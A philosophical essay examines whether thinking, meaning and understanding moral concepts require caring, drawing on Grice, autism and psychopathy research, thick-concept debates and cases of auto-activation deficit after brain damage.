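A better test is an analyst in another country who reads the transcripts. She never meets the prisoner, does the work for her salary, and wouldn't mind learning that a computer had produced every word. She writes, correctly, that he thinks the bridge is guarded, that he is wrong about this, and that he is frightened for his brother. A follower of Wittgenstein might say that she is only predicting the man, as a meteorologist predicts a storm, and doesn't fully grasp what "frightened" means. This is somewhat plausible for fear, since it would be odd to say someone understands the word if nobody's fear, including her own, had ever moved her to act. It is much less plausible for "he thinks the bridge is guarded". To understand that, she needs to know what would make the man's belief true and how he will act on it, and she knows both.

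The follower could add that the analyst learned these words as a child, among people who responded to her and to one another, and that a society as cold as she is could never have taught them to her. That may well be true of human beings, but so far it shows only that concern is a causal condition of having such concepts. Even if someone showed that nobody can grasp what a mind is without caring about one, the follower would still need Davidson's argument to extend the requirement to thoughts about bananas, which Robinson seems able to have before Friday arrives.

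## Does using language require attention to what others have in mind?

Even if Robinson can think about bananas before Friday arrives, he has nobody to tell about them until then. Telling seems to involve a second mind in a way that thinking doesn't. The British philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on this idea, in which a speaker who means something always has intentions about what will happen in someone else's mind.

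### Showing and telling

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two ways in which things mean something. Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, his spots didn't mean measles, but the rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and the bus isn't full. Grice thinks that this second kind of meaning, which can be wrong, depends on what people intend.

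Grice first suggests that someone means something if he intends to make an audience believe it. This is too weak. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief near the body intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but he hasn't told the detective anything. Grice therefore adds that the person must want the audience to recognise his intention. Even this isn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and he wants her to recognise that intention. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her.

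Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene might be a doodle, so Mr X has a reason to believe what it shows only if he sees that the person who drew it is trying to inform him. So, roughly, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

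The effect can also be an action. A policeman who waves a car to a stop relies on the driver's recognising what he wants, while one who stands in its way does not. The recognition also has to give the audience a reason to respond. Grice denies that a grunt would mean anything if a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised it as an attempt to make him blush.

### The states of mind in one request

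At dusk Joan says to her lodger, "Could you shut the hens in?" In Grice's later work, the immediate aim of a request is to give the hearer an intention. If Joan succeeds, her request involves four states of mind, each of which is about the one before:

1. The lodger intends to shut the hens in.
2. Joan intends him to form that intention.
3. The lodger recognises that she intends this.
4. Joan intends him to recognise it, and to agree partly because he does.

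The philosopher Peter Strawson argued in 1964 that Joan must also intend the lodger to recognise her intention in the fourth step, which adds a sixth step.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson extended the demand to hearers in relevance theory, which they set out in 1986. If Joan says only "It's getting dark", the words don't mention hens, and the lodger has to work out what she is trying to get across. In *Pragmatics and mind reading*, Mazzarella and Noveck (2021) describe the procedure he follows, according to the theory. He considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough to justify the effort of listening. Somebody who could only decode sentences would know that Joan had commented on the light, but might not realise that she wanted the hens brought in.

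All this suggests an argument that language requires attention to other minds:

1. To mean something, a speaker must intend an audience to recognise one of his intentions.
2. Nobody can intend this without being able to think about other people's mental states.
3. So a being that couldn't think about other people's mental states would mean nothing by its words.

Such a being would be like a parrot that squawks "Shut the hens in". The sentence means something in English, but the parrot hasn't asked for anything.

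Grice denies that the first premise fills conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". People rarely plan what to mean, and we normally take them to intend what their words usually convey. Joan doesn't have to run through four steps before she speaks. Her intentions show in what she would do if something went wrong, such as rephrasing the request if the lodger looked puzzled.

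### Autistic speakers

From the 1980s, many psychologists explained autism as a difficulty in attributing mental states, largely because autistic people often failed false-belief tasks at ages when others passed them. Happé (1993) used this idea to test relevance theory in *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism*.

Happé predicted that understanding similes would require no mindreading, metaphors would require thinking about a person's thoughts, and irony would require thinking about thoughts about thoughts. A hearer can take the simile "The lodger is like a bear in the morning" at face value. The metaphor "The lodger is a bear in the morning" is literally false, so the hearer has to see that the speaker wants to convey something else. If Joan looks out at a flooded garden and says "Lovely weather", the hearer also has to see what she thinks of the thought her words express.

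According to *Reasoning on Figurative Language*, Happé studied 18 autistic people aged 9 to 28 and sorted them into three groups by their results on false-belief tasks. The harder tasks asked what one character thought about another's thoughts. In one experiment, participants chose from several words to complete sentences, forming synonyms, similes or metaphors. O’Shea, Cersosimo and Engelhardt explain in *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2024) that those who failed both levels of false-belief task did worse than the others, but only on metaphors. *Metaphor Comprehension in Schizophrenic Patients* reports that Happé also linked understanding irony with success on the harder tasks.

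With 18 people in three groups, a few individuals could have greatly affected Happé's results. But even if the results are exactly right, they count against the argument that speech without mindreading is mere echoing. The participants who failed every false-belief task had no special difficulty with similes, so they understood a good deal of language. Her results suggest that only some uses of language require mindreading.

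In *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, Glüer and Pagin (2003) use the evidence against Grice himself. They argue that some autistic people speak well enough to count as speakers but have a severely impaired understanding of what it is to have beliefs. If meaning something required thoughts about other people's thoughts, these people would mean nothing by what they said. It is very hard to accept that someone who asks for orange juice and complains when he gets milk meant nothing by his request.

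Grice's defenders can reply that someone who fails a false-belief task may still have the intentions Grice describes. To ask for juice, a speaker needs his hearer to recognise what he wants, and nobody has to believe anything false. Kissine's *Pragmatics, Cognitive Flexibility and Autism Spectrum Disorders* presents evidence suggesting that autistic people have little trouble understanding other people's desires and intentions. For example, autistic children can tell an intended result from a lucky one, and can copy what an adult was trying to do even when they have only seen him fail. This reply works better for requests than for statements, because on Grice's theory a speaker who makes a statement intends to produce a belief.

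Later studies weakened the link between metaphor and false-belief tasks. O'Shea and colleagues report that when Courtenay Norbury tested 94 children aged 8 to 15, only those with language impairments struggled with metaphors, whether or not they had autistic features, and knowledge of word meanings predicted success better than false-belief results did. *The Relationship between Comprehension of Figurative Language by Japanese Children* (Oi, Tanaka and Ohoka, 2013) describes autistic children who understood metaphors as well as other children despite lacking even the simpler kind of mindreading. According to *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, irony has generally remained harder for autistic people, probably because it depends more on the speaker's attitude.

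An experiment by Lara Hochstein and colleagues, which Mazzarella and Noveck describe, separates knowing what words convey from keeping track of what a speaker knows. A puppet and a participant could see into only two of three boxes, and the puppet said, "Some of the boxes have strawberries." People usually take "some" to suggest "not all", but the puppet didn't know what was in the third box. When the researchers asked whether that box had strawberries, autistic participants were much less likely than others to say they didn't know, and most said no. They evidently understood the sentence and what it would normally suggest, but they seem to have taken less account of what the puppet could see.

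### What do false-belief tasks measure?

Many researchers now doubt that autism is a lack of theory of mind. Kissine argues that the standard false-belief task is difficult partly because people must switch between two conflicting pictures of the world. A card-sorting test, in which children sort cards first by colour and then by the animal on them, makes a similar demand without involving anybody's beliefs. Autistic children's results on this test strongly predict their results on theory-of-mind tasks.

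The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, raised a different objection in 2012. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, since non-autistic people are often poor at working out what autistic people think and feel. People don't usually conclude from this that non-autistic people lack a theory of mind.

*Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post, defends the older view with a 2009 study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues. Unlike non-autistic adults, autistic adults who could pass the spoken tests did not look in advance towards where a character would search. This evidence is relevant because the test doesn't depend on understanding a complicated question. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing results from such tests, even with non-autistic adults.

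If the critics are right, the autistic speakers in Glüer and Pagin's argument may understand beliefs well and fail the tasks for other reasons. They would then not be a counterexample to Grice. The same doubt applies to Happé's study, since her groups may have differed more in language or flexibility than in mindreading. So autism provides much weaker evidence than either side first thought, and it doesn't show that anyone merely echoes words.

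### Toddlers and simpler intentions

Small children raise the same problem for Grice, because they talk long before they pass the standard false-belief task. The disputed experiments with infants don't help him much, but easier spoken tests do. In one that Kissine describes, an experimenter says that Sam's puppy may be in the house or the garden and asks the child to guess which. If the child says the house, the experimenter says that Sam thinks the puppy is in the garden, and asks where Sam will look. Three-year-olds usually get this right, but they do badly if the experimenter first tells them where the puppy really is. This suggests that they can use another person's belief to predict what that person will do before they can easily set aside what they know to be true.

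Even younger children seem to want people to understand them. In a 1997 experiment by Helen Shwe and Ellen Markman, children of two and a half asked an adult for a toy. When the adult misunderstood but handed over the right toy anyway, the children clarified their request more often than when she had understood. They seem to have intended her to recognise their request as well as to act on it, which is close to what Grice requires.

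The philosopher Richard Moore argues that such intentions can be simpler than Grice's formula suggests. A child who catches her father's eye and then points at a biscuit makes it obvious both that she is addressing him and what she wants him to notice. She need not think about what he thinks she intends. Sperber has proposed something similar for hearers, which he calls naive optimism. In Mazzarella and Noveck's account, a naively optimistic hearer accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough and treats it as what the speaker meant, without representing the speaker's mental states. More cautious hearers allow that a speaker may be mistaken or trying to mislead them.

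These versions are much more plausible for toddlers, but they also weaken the argument from Grice. If a hearer can understand "The cat is in the garden" without thinking about the speaker's mind, then understanding it doesn't require mindreading. Mazzarella and Noveck prefer to say that the hearer uses a special form of mindreading that works only for communication. But if that process doesn't have to represent anyone's mental states, calling it mindreading is mostly a choice of words.

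It is also uncertain whether learning a language requires attention to others. Joint attention is looking at something together with another person, as when a child follows her mother's gaze to a dog. Kissine, in *Facing the complexity of language in autism*, discusses a study of autistic children that measured joint attention at about age two. Children with less of it had weaker language at that age, but it was unrelated to how much their language had grown by age five.

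### People who talk without meaning to

Galen Strawson (2018), who also imagined the Weather Watchers, thinks a language could flourish among beings with no intention of communicating. In *Language without communication intention*, he calls these beings the As. Thoughts occur to them in English, and they sometimes voice one aloud, as involuntarily as people hiccup. They can't speak on purpose, and it has never occurred to them that anyone might. When one blurts out "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill", another, who can't help understanding the sentence, takes a basket and returns with mushrooms. Their children learn the language by hearing adults describe whatever is nearby.

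Strawson argues that the As have a real language. They take the same sounds to mean the same things, because they learned them from one another, and they regularly get true information this way. In his view, linguistic meaning requires beings who take sounds to mean something, but nobody has to mean anything by them. He adds that a man with brain damage could lose all idea of intentional communication and still read and understand science textbooks.

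But the As are not a clear example of language without mindreading. Strawson says each of them assumes that the others say only what they believe and give words the same meanings as it does, and these are assumptions about other minds. A more useful example is his Ds, silent villagers who hear what seem to them to be sentences coming from an object with no mind. By pure luck, the sentences are nearly always true and useful. Strawson doesn't think the Ds have a language, but he does think linguistic meaning exists in their village in an important respect.

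Galen Strawson's father, Peter Strawson, had already warned against this kind of reasoning in 1969. He called it "a kind of bogus arithmetic of concepts" to start with speech addressed to an audience, take away the audience, and assume that what remains can be understood on its own. Galen Strawson tries to meet this challenge by describing the As in detail, but he stipulates that they hear sounds as sentences, and a follower of Grice will deny that they could do so.

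The case of the man with brain damage is harder to dismiss. Before his injury he understood "The Moon has less mass than the Earth" in the ordinary way. It would be strange if he stopped understanding it just because he had forgotten what it is to tell somebody something. If he still understands it, communication may have been essential for learning the sentence without being part of understanding it.

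Strawson's As need only make statements, and he grants that understanding questions and commands probably does require the idea of communicative intention. The injured man could read about the Moon, but he might not know what to make of Joan's request. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) similarly distinguishes self-contained texts, which someone may be able to understand without considering the author, from face-to-face conversation, where people need to keep track of what the other person knows and has accepted.

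Strawson also requires consciousness. He imagines beings who behave exactly like the As but have no experiences, and denies that their sounds mean anything. Like Searle's, this condition does not itself require caring.

### Does the con artist mean what he says?

A fraudster phones an elderly woman, says he works for her bank, and tells her that thieves are emptying her account. He satisfies Grice's analysis of meaning, since he intends her to believe the story because she recognises that he is trying to inform her of it. He probably pays closer attention to her mind than an honest bank clerk would, since he has to notice her suspicions and guess what would reassure her.

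Grice holds that when a speaker gives someone information in order to make him do something, that further purpose doesn't affect what the speaker's words mean. So "Thieves are emptying your account" means the same whether the caller is a thief or a clerk who is worried about the customer.

The con artist cares what the woman believes, but only because he needs her to transfer the money. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot with an elderly woman's voice, to waste fraudsters' time. A fraudster who reached Daisy would have meant something by his story, just as he would have with a real pensioner. He would be annoyed to learn later that he had lost forty minutes to a chatbot, but he would have had no reason to care that he was talking to a mindless machine if it had sent him the money.

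A follower of Grice could reply that the fraudster must at least believe he is talking to somebody. If he knew that Daisy had no mind, he might utter the same sentences only to get a result, much as he would type a code into a cash machine. This may be right, but believing that someone is on the line is different from caring whether anyone is. A bored railway announcer who can't see the platform may say at two in the morning that the next train is twenty minutes late. He intends anyone waiting to understand him, but he doesn't care whether anyone is there.

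A speaker can use even a sentence like "I'm worried about you" meaningfully without caring about the listener. The con artist may well say it to the woman, and he would be lying, which would be impossible if the sentence meant nothing when he used it.

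## Can someone who does not care about the good understand it?

A con artist who tells an elderly woman that he is worried about her knows what his words mean. If her daughter later called the fraud cruel, he would understand her well enough to deny it. Some philosophers still doubt that he, or anyone who cares about very little, could fully understand "cruel", "dignified" or "a wasted life". Their claim is narrower than Haugeland's or Davidson's, because they can allow that such a person could think about bananas and bank accounts.

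"Cruel" both describes an act and condemns it. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such concepts thick. They call "good" and "wrong" thin, because someone who hears only that an act was wrong learns very little about what happened. Many thick concepts belong to a particular way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* mentions "chaste", which belongs to one kind of sexual morality, and points out that some societies may have no concept of courage at all.

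### Can the description be separated from the approval?

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that such words have a descriptive meaning and an evaluative meaning, and that a speaker can use them with only the descriptive one. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he called "good" primarily evaluative, because people use it mainly to commend things, and "industrious" secondarily evaluative, because its descriptive meaning is more firmly fixed than its evaluative meaning. A man who thinks hard work is for fools may say "industrious" with contempt, but he can still apply it to the same colleagues as everyone else does. If "cruel" works in the same way, someone who doesn't mind cruelty can learn the descriptive meaning and identify cruel acts as well as anyone.

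John McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, examines the 1981 essay in which McDowell explained why. Applied to "cruel", the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the descriptive part of "cruel" can stand alone, cruel acts have something in common that a person could describe without evaluating anything.
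2. An outsider who learned to recognise that feature could apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, even if he had no idea why anybody objected to cruelty.
3. But there may be no such feature. Perhaps only someone who sees the point of objecting to cruel acts can see what they have in common.
4. In that case, the outsider would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

An outsider who does not care about the good might try to learn what "cruel" means by noting when people use the word. People call it cruel when a boy pulls the wings off a fly, a teacher reads a pupil's love letter to the class, or a father reads a newspaper throughout his daughter's recital. They don't call it cruel when a dentist drills a tooth, a coach sends exhausted rowers round again, or a doctor tells a man that he is dying, though these may cause more suffering. The outsider might try the definition "deliberately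 causes suffering", but that seems to include the dentist. "Deliberately causes suffering for no good reason" is much better, but it isn't a neutral description, because he has to know what counts as a good reason to apply it.

Hare's defender can answer that the outsider needs to know only what these people count as a good reason, which is a fact about them. How much this helps depends on whether their reasons follow any rule. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who denies that thick concepts can be broken down in this way is committed to radical holism and particularism. Roughly, this means that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, and no general principle settles which. If that is right, no list of accepted reasons would ever be complete.

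Still, people can learn patterns that they can't describe. Most of us recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is distinctive about it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that children learn value words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, so the examples must share some pattern that the children pick up. McDowell could accept this and say that only people who see the point of the word can detect the pattern. But that is a claim about what people can learn, and it is far from obvious. The reader who learned about embarrassment from a thousand novels might learn to sort cruel acts in the same way, even if cruelty had never bothered her.

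McDowell supports his view with Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. The examples he has seen don't rule this out. The rest of us write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. McDowell thinks that using "cruel" also depends on shared responses, including a sense of what is important. But people can add two without caring about numbers. So Wittgenstein's example suggests that speakers need some responses in common, but McDowell needs a further reason to think that concern is one of them.

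### An observer who does not share the values

Williams agreed that an outsider could not predict how people would use a thick concept from a neutral description alone. But in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he describes an observer who grasps, in imagination, the point of a community's values and can then anticipate what its members will say, although she never adopts their values. For example, an anthropologist who has no objection to any food might learn what a village counts as unclean so well that she could correctly classify a dish nobody there had ever cooked.

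Williams thought that the anthropologist would still differ from the villagers in how she could use their words. He compared her to people who know the slang of a school they don't belong to. They fully understand the words but can't use them in the ordinary way without passing themselves off as pupils. Similarly, the anthropologist can say "They would call this unclean" but can't sincerely say "This is unclean." This limits what she can assert but doesn't seem to limit what she understands.

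McDowell is closer to Williams than he first appears, because he requires the outsider only to try to make sense of what the community admires, not to admire it. Both rely on imagination, which has to start from something. The anthropologist presumably finds some things disgusting, and she can use that disgust as a model. A being that had never cared about anything would have no such model. So Williams's observer is strong evidence that people can understand a value word without caring about that value, but she isn't evidence that they could understand it without ever having cared about anything.

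"A wasted life" is harder to learn by observation than "unclean", because the people who use it disagree so much. The phrase resembles thin concepts such as "good", which, as Bergqvist notes, neither Hare nor Williams thought were guided by the world. Suppose a woman spends forty years trying to breed a blue rose and never succeeds. Her brother thinks she wasted her life, and her assistant doesn't. Their neighbour lives from day to day and has never cared how his own life is going as a whole, but he can still understand both of them. He knows that the brother thinks she gave up things worth having and got nothing for them, and that the assistant thinks the attempt was worth making. He could probably guess what each would say about a failed inventor.

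The neighbour would have no view of his own about who was right. Most people also have no view about whether there is life on a particular distant planet, but they understand the question. A defender of the concern requirement can reply that those people lack evidence, whereas the neighbour would still have no view after learning everything about the roses. That difference means he can follow the argument between the brother and the assistant but can't take part in it, which is a smaller failing than not understanding what they say.

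### Looking again, and knowing why

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that knowing another person takes a kind of love. In an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, noisy and childish, but always behaves beautifully towards her. Murdoch supposes the young woman has emigrated or died, so any change is only in the mother's mind. The mother admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and high-spirited rather than vulgar and noisy.

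Murdoch calls this "attention", a word she took from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze directed at an individual. The mother has learned which thick words fit her daughter-in-law, though she has no new information about what the younger woman did. If Murdoch is right, we can discover some truths about people only by looking at them in this way.

But the mother may simply have become kinder. Murdoch herself allows that the mother may have other motives, such as not wanting to think that her son has made a mistake. Justice seems to be most of what distinguishes seeing the young woman better from seeing her more favourably, and a fair-minded stranger could also notice her own snobbery and make allowances for it. Love seems to contribute the patience to keep looking when nobody would blame you for stopping. Few people would reconsider an absent daughter-in-law for years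 out of fairness alone, so love is an important help in understanding her, but it doesn't follow that love is part of the understanding itself.

Alison Hills gives a more exact account of moral understanding in her 2009 paper "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology". Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons yourself, and do the same for similar cases. Even if Eleanor memorised her friend's explanation, she might not be able to tell whether it applied to oysters.

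None of these abilities is a form of caring. A clever but indifferent man might explain that farm animals suffer, that oysters probably don't, and that whether it is acceptable to eat eggs depends on how people keep the hens, yet still eat meat. Those who think he doesn't understand can either predict that he will fail at one of the abilities Hills lists, at least in difficult cases, or say that someone could have all of them and still not understand. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence about that prediction.

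### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty and a lack of empathy and guilt. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared one patient's condition to colour-blindness. Cleckley writes that the patient "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" but has no way of realising that he doesn't (quoted in Sackris, *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*).

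In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this idea with a task designed for children. Children as young as three distinguish conventions from moral rules. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even then. Blair compared ten psychopathic inmates with ten who were not psychopathic. The psychopathic inmates were much less likely to make this distinction, and less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why something was wrong.

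Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, but they did the opposite, tending to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. He suggested that they were trying to look reformed to improve their chances of release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that these answers could also be evidence that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) prevented offenders from looking virtuous by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, so offenders who wanted to look virtuous had to pick the right half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they chose, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. According to Levy, one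 of these groups was the emotional traits, which include callousness and lack of remorse, so the study weakened Blair's result but left some sign that feeling matters.

Levy objects that the new version also changed the question. Blair had asked inmates what they thought was wrong, whereas these offenders had to work out what most people would think was wrong, and an anthropologist can do that for a morality she rejects. Telling them how many items belonged in each half also made the task easier. These are good objections to the conclusion that psychopaths have moral knowledge. But McDowell's outsider was supposed to find it difficult to predict other people's judgments, so the offenders' success counts against McDowell to some extent. It doesn't count for much, because everyone has heard people condemn hitting many times, and new cases are harder.

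*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), the best later meta-analysis, covers different tests. It combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five people. Others asked participants to rank reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save one's dying wife, and gave higher scores to those who preferred general principles to self-interest. Overall, psychopathy correlated at 0.14 with unusual or less advanced answers, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

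The dilemmas are a poor measure of understanding. The meta-analysis counted willingness to push the man as a sign of a deficit, but a utilitarian who agonised over all six lives might give the same answer as someone who didn't mind killing. Ranking reasons is closer to what Hills has in mind, and for those tests the correlation was 0.10, not statistically significant. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) studied 191 American undergraduates in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*. Coldheartedness barely correlated with the quality of the students' moral reasoning (−0.08), while a broader measure of selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes correlated modestly with it (−0.29). But most undergraduates care about many things, so these figures may not apply to people who care about very little.

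Other studies suggest that psychopathic people differ from others more in what they value or would do than in what they know. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) asked 102 students whether an action was acceptable in each of a series of dilemmas, and whether they would take it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

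Two findings are more favourable to the concern requirement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies which found that psychopathy impaired people's judgments about frightening others but hardly affected their judgments about hurting them physically. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

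The result about fear seems to fit what a defender of the concern requirement would predict, but psychopathic people also seem to be less sensitive to other people's fear, so they may misjudge threats because they don't realise how frightening the threats are. A man who can't tell that his practical joke has terrified a child lacks information that somebody could give him. His case would support the requirement only if he knew that the child was terrified and still couldn't see why that made the joke cruel.

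It isn't certain that psychopaths lack concern. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarises a systematic review that found little evidence that people the standard checklist identifies as psychopathic differ from others in their capacity for empathy. If the review is right, their nearly normal judgments are little evidence of what people without concern can understand. Even a very callous man usually resents being cheated. He can use that resentment as a model for other people's, as the anthropologist uses her disgust, so he can't be a counterexample to the claim that understanding value words requires having cared about something.

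### What would a better test look like?

Levy predicts that if researchers ask the right questions, psychopaths who have nothing to gain by making a good impression will deny that some moral rules bind them. That would be evidence that they don't believe what they say about right and wrong, but not that they fail to understand it. An atheist may deny that a religion's dietary laws bind him and still understand them better than many believers do.

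A test based on the abilities Hills describes would be more informative. Researchers could present pairs of unfamiliar cases that differ in one important respect. In one case, for example, a nurse holds down a screaming child to vaccinate him. In the other, an older boy holds the child down to make him watch another child smash his model aeroplane. Participants would say which act was cruel, explain why, and suggest a change that would reverse their answer, such as the nurse having a painless vaccine in the next room and not bothering to fetch it. The researchers would have to match participants for intelligence and skill at recognising emotions. They would also need a measure of concern that did not depend on criminal behaviour, as scores on the standard psychopathy checklist partly do.

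If uncaring people did well on familiar cases and badly on new ones, McDowell's prediction would have some support. But people generally notice more about things that interest them. Someone bored by football misses most of what happens in a match, but could learn to see it if his job depended on it. So the researchers would also need to test whether practice, or payment for good answers, closed the gap. If it did, caring would only be the usual way of learning to apply these words.

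If uncaring people did as well as everybody else, a defender could still insist that they can state the reasons without grasping them, as many critics say of AI systems that give sensible moral explanations. Joan's lodger can explain exactly why she will be miserable if the fox gets in, yet he stays in his chair, and he does seem to be missing something. But the defender has to say what he is missing. If grasping a reason just means being moved by it, then it follows trivially that nobody can grasp what is wrong with cruelty without caring about it. An indifferent person could still know which acts are cruel, explain why, and judge the next case correctly.

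## What remains of thought when people lose motivation or concern for themselves?

Psychopathic offenders may be callous, but they still want things for themselves. After certain kinds of brain damage, people want almost nothing or stop minding what happens to their own bodies. If thought in general requires caring about something, people with such damage should have trouble thinking.

### The professor who thought of nothing

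A 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning lost interest in his job, his garden and his food within a few weeks. Small strokes had damaged both sides of his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reports that he recovered little over the next seven years. He would sit silently in front of the neurologist until he heard a question, then answer briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said, "Nothing." He wasn't sad or bored, and he ate only on principle.

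The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described what neurologists now usually call auto-activation deficit in 1981. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients whose intellectual capacities were normal and whose inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. *Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) gives examples from a review by Laplane and Bruno Dubois. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move. A businessman did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when someone prompted him.

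A good bridge player has to remember which cards have been played, work out from the bidding what the others hold, and plan several tricks ahead, so it would be very strange to say that the businessman had no thoughts about the cards. But he must have been trying to win tricks, at least while the game lasted, so his case doesn't refute functionalists who think that belief requires some desire. It is evidence against the stronger view that nobody can think about something without caring about it, if caring requires more than having an aim that somebody else prompted.

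These patients' test results are not perfect. The professor had intact memory and normal concentration, but he did very badly on a card-sorting test in which people work out by trial and error whether to sort by colour, shape or number. After 50 cards he still hadn't found the first rule. Someone who thinks caring is part of thinking could say his thinking had suffered.

Two other cases suggest that such problems are separate from the loss of concern. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, studied LD, a 26-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen after a heroin overdose. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his ratings for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75 per cent, but his memory did not improve. On one test he recalled 15 words without help at the first assessment and 13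 at the second, compared with about 39 for healthy people. Habib describes the opposite pattern in a 58-year-old salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia. His memory and abstract reasoning gradually recovered over a year, but he remained as indifferent as before.

### Is the mind really empty?

When nothing mattered to the professor, he apparently stopped thinking until someone else gave him a reason to start. This might seem to support the view that thinking requires caring about something.

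Not all such patients report this emptiness. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) studied 13 people with auto-activation deficit. Six described a complete mental blank while awake and one a partial blank; the other six were apathetic but did not report an empty mind. The researchers also woke the patients from REM sleep, when people dream most vividly. Four reported dreams, compared with 92 per cent of healthy participants, and two of those four had a mental blank during the day. Their dreams were short and unemotional, but they were still about something, and they arose without anyone prompting the patients to think.

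A person whose mind is empty can also still have beliefs. The professor could answer a question about his work immediately, so he presumably knew the answer while he sat thinking of nothing, just as people know their own names while asleep. His case suggests that motivation usually gets thinking started, which would make it a cause of thinking rather than part of what thinking is.

A defender of the concern requirement could reply that the neurologist's question briefly made something matter to him, perhaps answering it. But a wish that lasts only until the question is answered is just a passing desire, and most accounts of caring require more than that.

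### How much concern is left?

These patients have not lost all concern. Habib describes one of Laplane's early patients, who felt an "absolute necessity" to go on counting until he reached a multiple of nine. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that a 70-year-old teacher called her nephew's death "quite tragic" and said that it would once have devastated her but was now not such a big deal. She evidently knew what "tragic" meant and when to use it. But she also remembered what it was like to be devastated, so her case doesn't show that someone who had never cared could understand the word.

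More may matter to the patients than their inaction suggests. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to, and the two groups did equally well. In another, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the amount at stake, but those with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet the amount at stake had much the same effect on both groups' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

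Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of rewards. If they are right, money still mattered to these patients in some way, but this made no difference to what they did. The evidence is not conclusive, because sweating shows arousal rather than caring, and people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic themselves. Still, it would be risky to infer from a patient's inactivity that nothing matters to him.

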